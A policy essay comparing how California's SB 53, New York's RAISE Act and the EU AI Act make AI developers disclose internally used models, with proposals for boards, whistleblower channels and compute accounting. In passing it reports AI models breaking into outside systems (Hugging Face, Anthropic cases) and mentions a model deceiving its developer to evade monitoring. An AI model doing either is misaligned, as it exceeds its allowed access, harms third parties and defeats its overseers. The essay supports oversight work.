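California's SB 53 is unusual because it covers unreleased models. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer.

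An official who reads a summary might learn about an unannounced model. But the law doesn't require a list of models, and a developer that hasn't assessed a model has nothing to summarise. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a developer has bad news or no news, which is the problem Dye described. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring each developer to publish a framework for assessing internal use and to comply with it, though each developer writes its own framework.

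The state also has few ways to check whether a summary is complete. An earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) records that late amendments also replaced public disclosure of the internal-use assessments with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

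A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be required to provide these summaries. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, mild penalties like this can backfire. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict companies' internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know the information", which may keep the summaries from the state's legislators. The law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to legislators and the governor, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The office's annual report to the legislature, which begins in 2027, covers only incidents.

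Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow in that losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury.

The first well-known test of this definition went badly. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

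A secret government project could be entirely exempt from SB 53. The law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A federal agency could therefore put a secrecy clause in the contract that overrides the developer's duty to report to California.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, defends the basic design. The state lets companies choose their own precautions and collects evidence for better rules, because AI changes so quickly that rules may be wrong if written early and useless if written late. But the report finds that California needs stronger evaluation and more information about serious incidents. One of its authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will need people who can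 interpret what companies send.

In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. They create a framework for organisations that verify AI models and a register of auditors, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as a state-recognised system for auditing AI. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a state power to shut models down. Testing during training would let an outsider find out about a model before staff started to rely on it, but it is only a recommendation.

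### An anonymous route to the directors

SB 53 also gives directors a source of information besides managers. Large developers must let certain employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or breaking the law. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and, at least once a quarter, share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not share that report with the accused person.

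Such a channel, like the hotline that OpenAI's new board set up, might have helped Mira Murati in 2023. The rule would not have entitled Altman to see a report about a false safety clearance, because the report would have accused him. The directors would have learned of her concern from the company itself and could have asked for an investigation before deciding whether to fire anyone.

But the law might not have covered her, because it gives this channel only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices by chance that a test is missing may not qualify, and contractors don't. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who was protected. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations,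 but it does not give them this route to the board.

A complaint that the chief executive isn't candid would probably not qualify either, unless it concerned a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. Telling directors that a model had passed a review it never underwent might be a breach, because the law's ban on misleading statements isn't expressly limited to public ones. No court has decided whether the ban covers what executives tell their own board.

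The company also runs the reporting channel, and SB 53 doesn't specify who should handle the reports. If the handler works for the accused executive, leaving that executive off the quarterly distribution list may do little. An accused director could also demand the file under section 220(d), and the company would have to argue that the director's purpose was improper. A board could avoid most of these problems by having an outside law firm receive the reports and send them directly to the independent directors.

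### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. As amended, the act closely follows California's SB 53, including its provisions on summaries of risk from internal use, but developers will have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident. They will report to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

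The European Union's AI Act comes closer to making a developer disclose a model that management would rather not mention. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training reaches 10²⁵ computing operations, or after it becomes known that it will. California's threshold is ten times as high. Because the duty depends on the amount of computation, it applies even if nobody has judged the model dangerous, and it can apply before release.

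It is disputed whether the act's notification duty covers a model that stays inside the company. Stix and colleagues argue that it could, because the act applies to AI that a developer puts into service "for own use" and exempts only the research that comes before that. But the act defines putting into service for AI systems, while the notification duty concerns models. A recital (an introductory passage) also excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Stix and colleagues discuss a different recital, on research, and point out that EU courts don't let recitals override the act's binding articles. Their reading is plausible, but a company that wanted to keep a model secret would have a reasonable argument against it.

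Most leading developers, though not Meta, have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time it goes on the market. The report covers the model's risks and how the company uses it, including to develop other models. The AI Office should therefore learn about internal use, but perhaps only after the company has been using the model for months.

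The Code also asks companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another independent body, that the company's risk controls are adequate. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model to the AI Office within five days, so an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would be much more likely to be reportable in Europe than in California.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts the EU's disclosures, which go directly to regulators, with the reports that California makes developers publish. Regulators can read material that would be unsafe to publish, and the European Commission can also demand documents and access to a model to test it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

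The rules already in force compare as follows:

| | Would it reveal a model that management has not mentioned? | Who could end it? | What if the company refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director's right to inspect records | Only if the director asks for records that show it | Whoever can remove the director | A court can order the inspection |
| OpenAI committee chair's access | Only if the company's board hears of it | OpenAI and California together | The state can go to court |
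| SB 53 summaries | Only if the developer has assessed the model | State or federal legislators | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 staff channel | Yes, if a covered employee reports it | State or federal legislators | An employee can sue |
| EU notification | Yes, if the act covers the model | EU legislators | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

It is harder to ensure that overseers get complete information than to give them access to some of it. The Commission can test a model itself, and a director can compare a briefing with the underlying files, but California's officials have only a summary. The assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* might be able to check such a summary against raw results, but only within a scope they have agreed with OpenAI.

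### Proposals for internal models

Stix and colleagues propose two bodies to control how a company uses its AI models internally. A team of staff would test each advanced model before anyone used it for internal work, then report to an independent board. The board would decide whether the company could use the model, who could use it, and for what purposes. Its members could be outside experts or, if the model mattered for national security, government officials.

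The board could review daily use, audit who had access, hear staff concerns through its own reporting channels and require outside tests, so it would not have to rely on the team's report. Software would alert it to unusual activity and keep logs for later review. This would have helped with Anthropic's break-ins, when no one had read the evidence in the company's own files, but only if the software could identify that evidence.

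Developers usually publish a system card only at release, but Stix and colleagues want companies to share one before internal use. They would give the public only an outline of the safeguards, partly to avoid encouraging a race between developers.

Other dangerous industries already work this way. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency to test an unregistered pesticide, and must submit earlier safety test results to get one. The agency learns about the product because testing it without a permit is illegal. The AI proposal is weaker, since companies would adopt it voluntarily and often appoint the board themselves. Stix and colleagues concede that such a board's value depends on who can disband or overrule it, and cite OpenAI's 2023 board as a warning.

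*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson and co-authors, recommends that each developer share information about its models' capabilities, the rules the models should follow, and how the company uses its computing power. It also recommends giving several independent groups access to the models, so that a few executives can't keep the best ones to themselves. Governments, it says, should require these measures through purchasing contracts, regulation and legislation.

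Reports on computing power could reveal an undeclared model. If each of a company's chips performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours. A company with 100,000 such chips has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, so the secret model would use about 13% of the total. An overseer who added up the declared projects would notice a gap of that size.

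An overseer could ask where a company's computing power had gone without knowing the name of the model it was used for. Managers could still account for the missing computing power by labelling the work "experiments", so someone would need to check a sample of the labels. This method would also miss a company that made an existing model much more capable with a small amount of extra training.

Davidson and co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They expect government oversight to be harder to remove, because no company can abolish it alone. A head of state running a secret project would have more influence over government oversight than a company would.

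Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes compulsory logs of what governments' own AI systems do, and automatic alerts to a court or a legislative committee when one behaves suspiciously. Developers could have the same logs and alerts, with each alert going to the safety committee and management at the same time. Managers would then have no say in whether the committee heard about an incident, though they could still explain it.

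### Leaks, cost and directors who don't ask

All these measures give secrets to more people. The usual response is to restrict what each overseer can do with those secrets. SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries from public-records requests, and a Delaware court can attach conditions to a director's inspection. A company that fears a leak could therefore ask for safeguards, a narrower request than asking to withhold the material.

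TechNet and other industry groups opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, which cautioned that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest changes to the bill. The burden on companies is a stronger objection to some measures than to others. Summarising an assessment that a company has already made takes little work. Waiting for an independent board to approve each internal model could delay a company by weeks in a race measured in months. Companies would be reluctant to accept this unless their rivals had to do the same, which is an argument for putting the requirement in law.

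More rights could also give directors more documents than they can read. No part-time director could read even a thousandth of the documents that Wells Fargo's investigators searched. Directors would do better to choose a few figures in advance and receive them every month, such as the number of models in internal use, how many people use each model, how many tests each model failed and how many staff reports remain open. They could then use their inspection rights to check a random sample of the files behind those figures.

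Directors may also prefer not to ask questions, because they might find a warning and then have to act on it. A cautious director might meet Delaware's duty to maintain a reporting system by setting up a respectable one and never looking beyond it. The quarterly staff reports under SB 53 partly remove this temptation, because they arrive whether or not anyone has asked, and a director who has read one can't truthfully claim not to have known what it said.

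Managers might respond to these rights by writing less down, much as Aghion and Tirole's manager tells a board less when it can overrule him. This would hide opinions and plans better than it would hide information about the models, because training runs and AI agents leave records automatically. An engineer who switched those records off would have to explain why. A rule against deleting the records would help. SB 53 already has a similar rule, which requires a developer that redacts a document it publishes under the law to keep the full version for five years.
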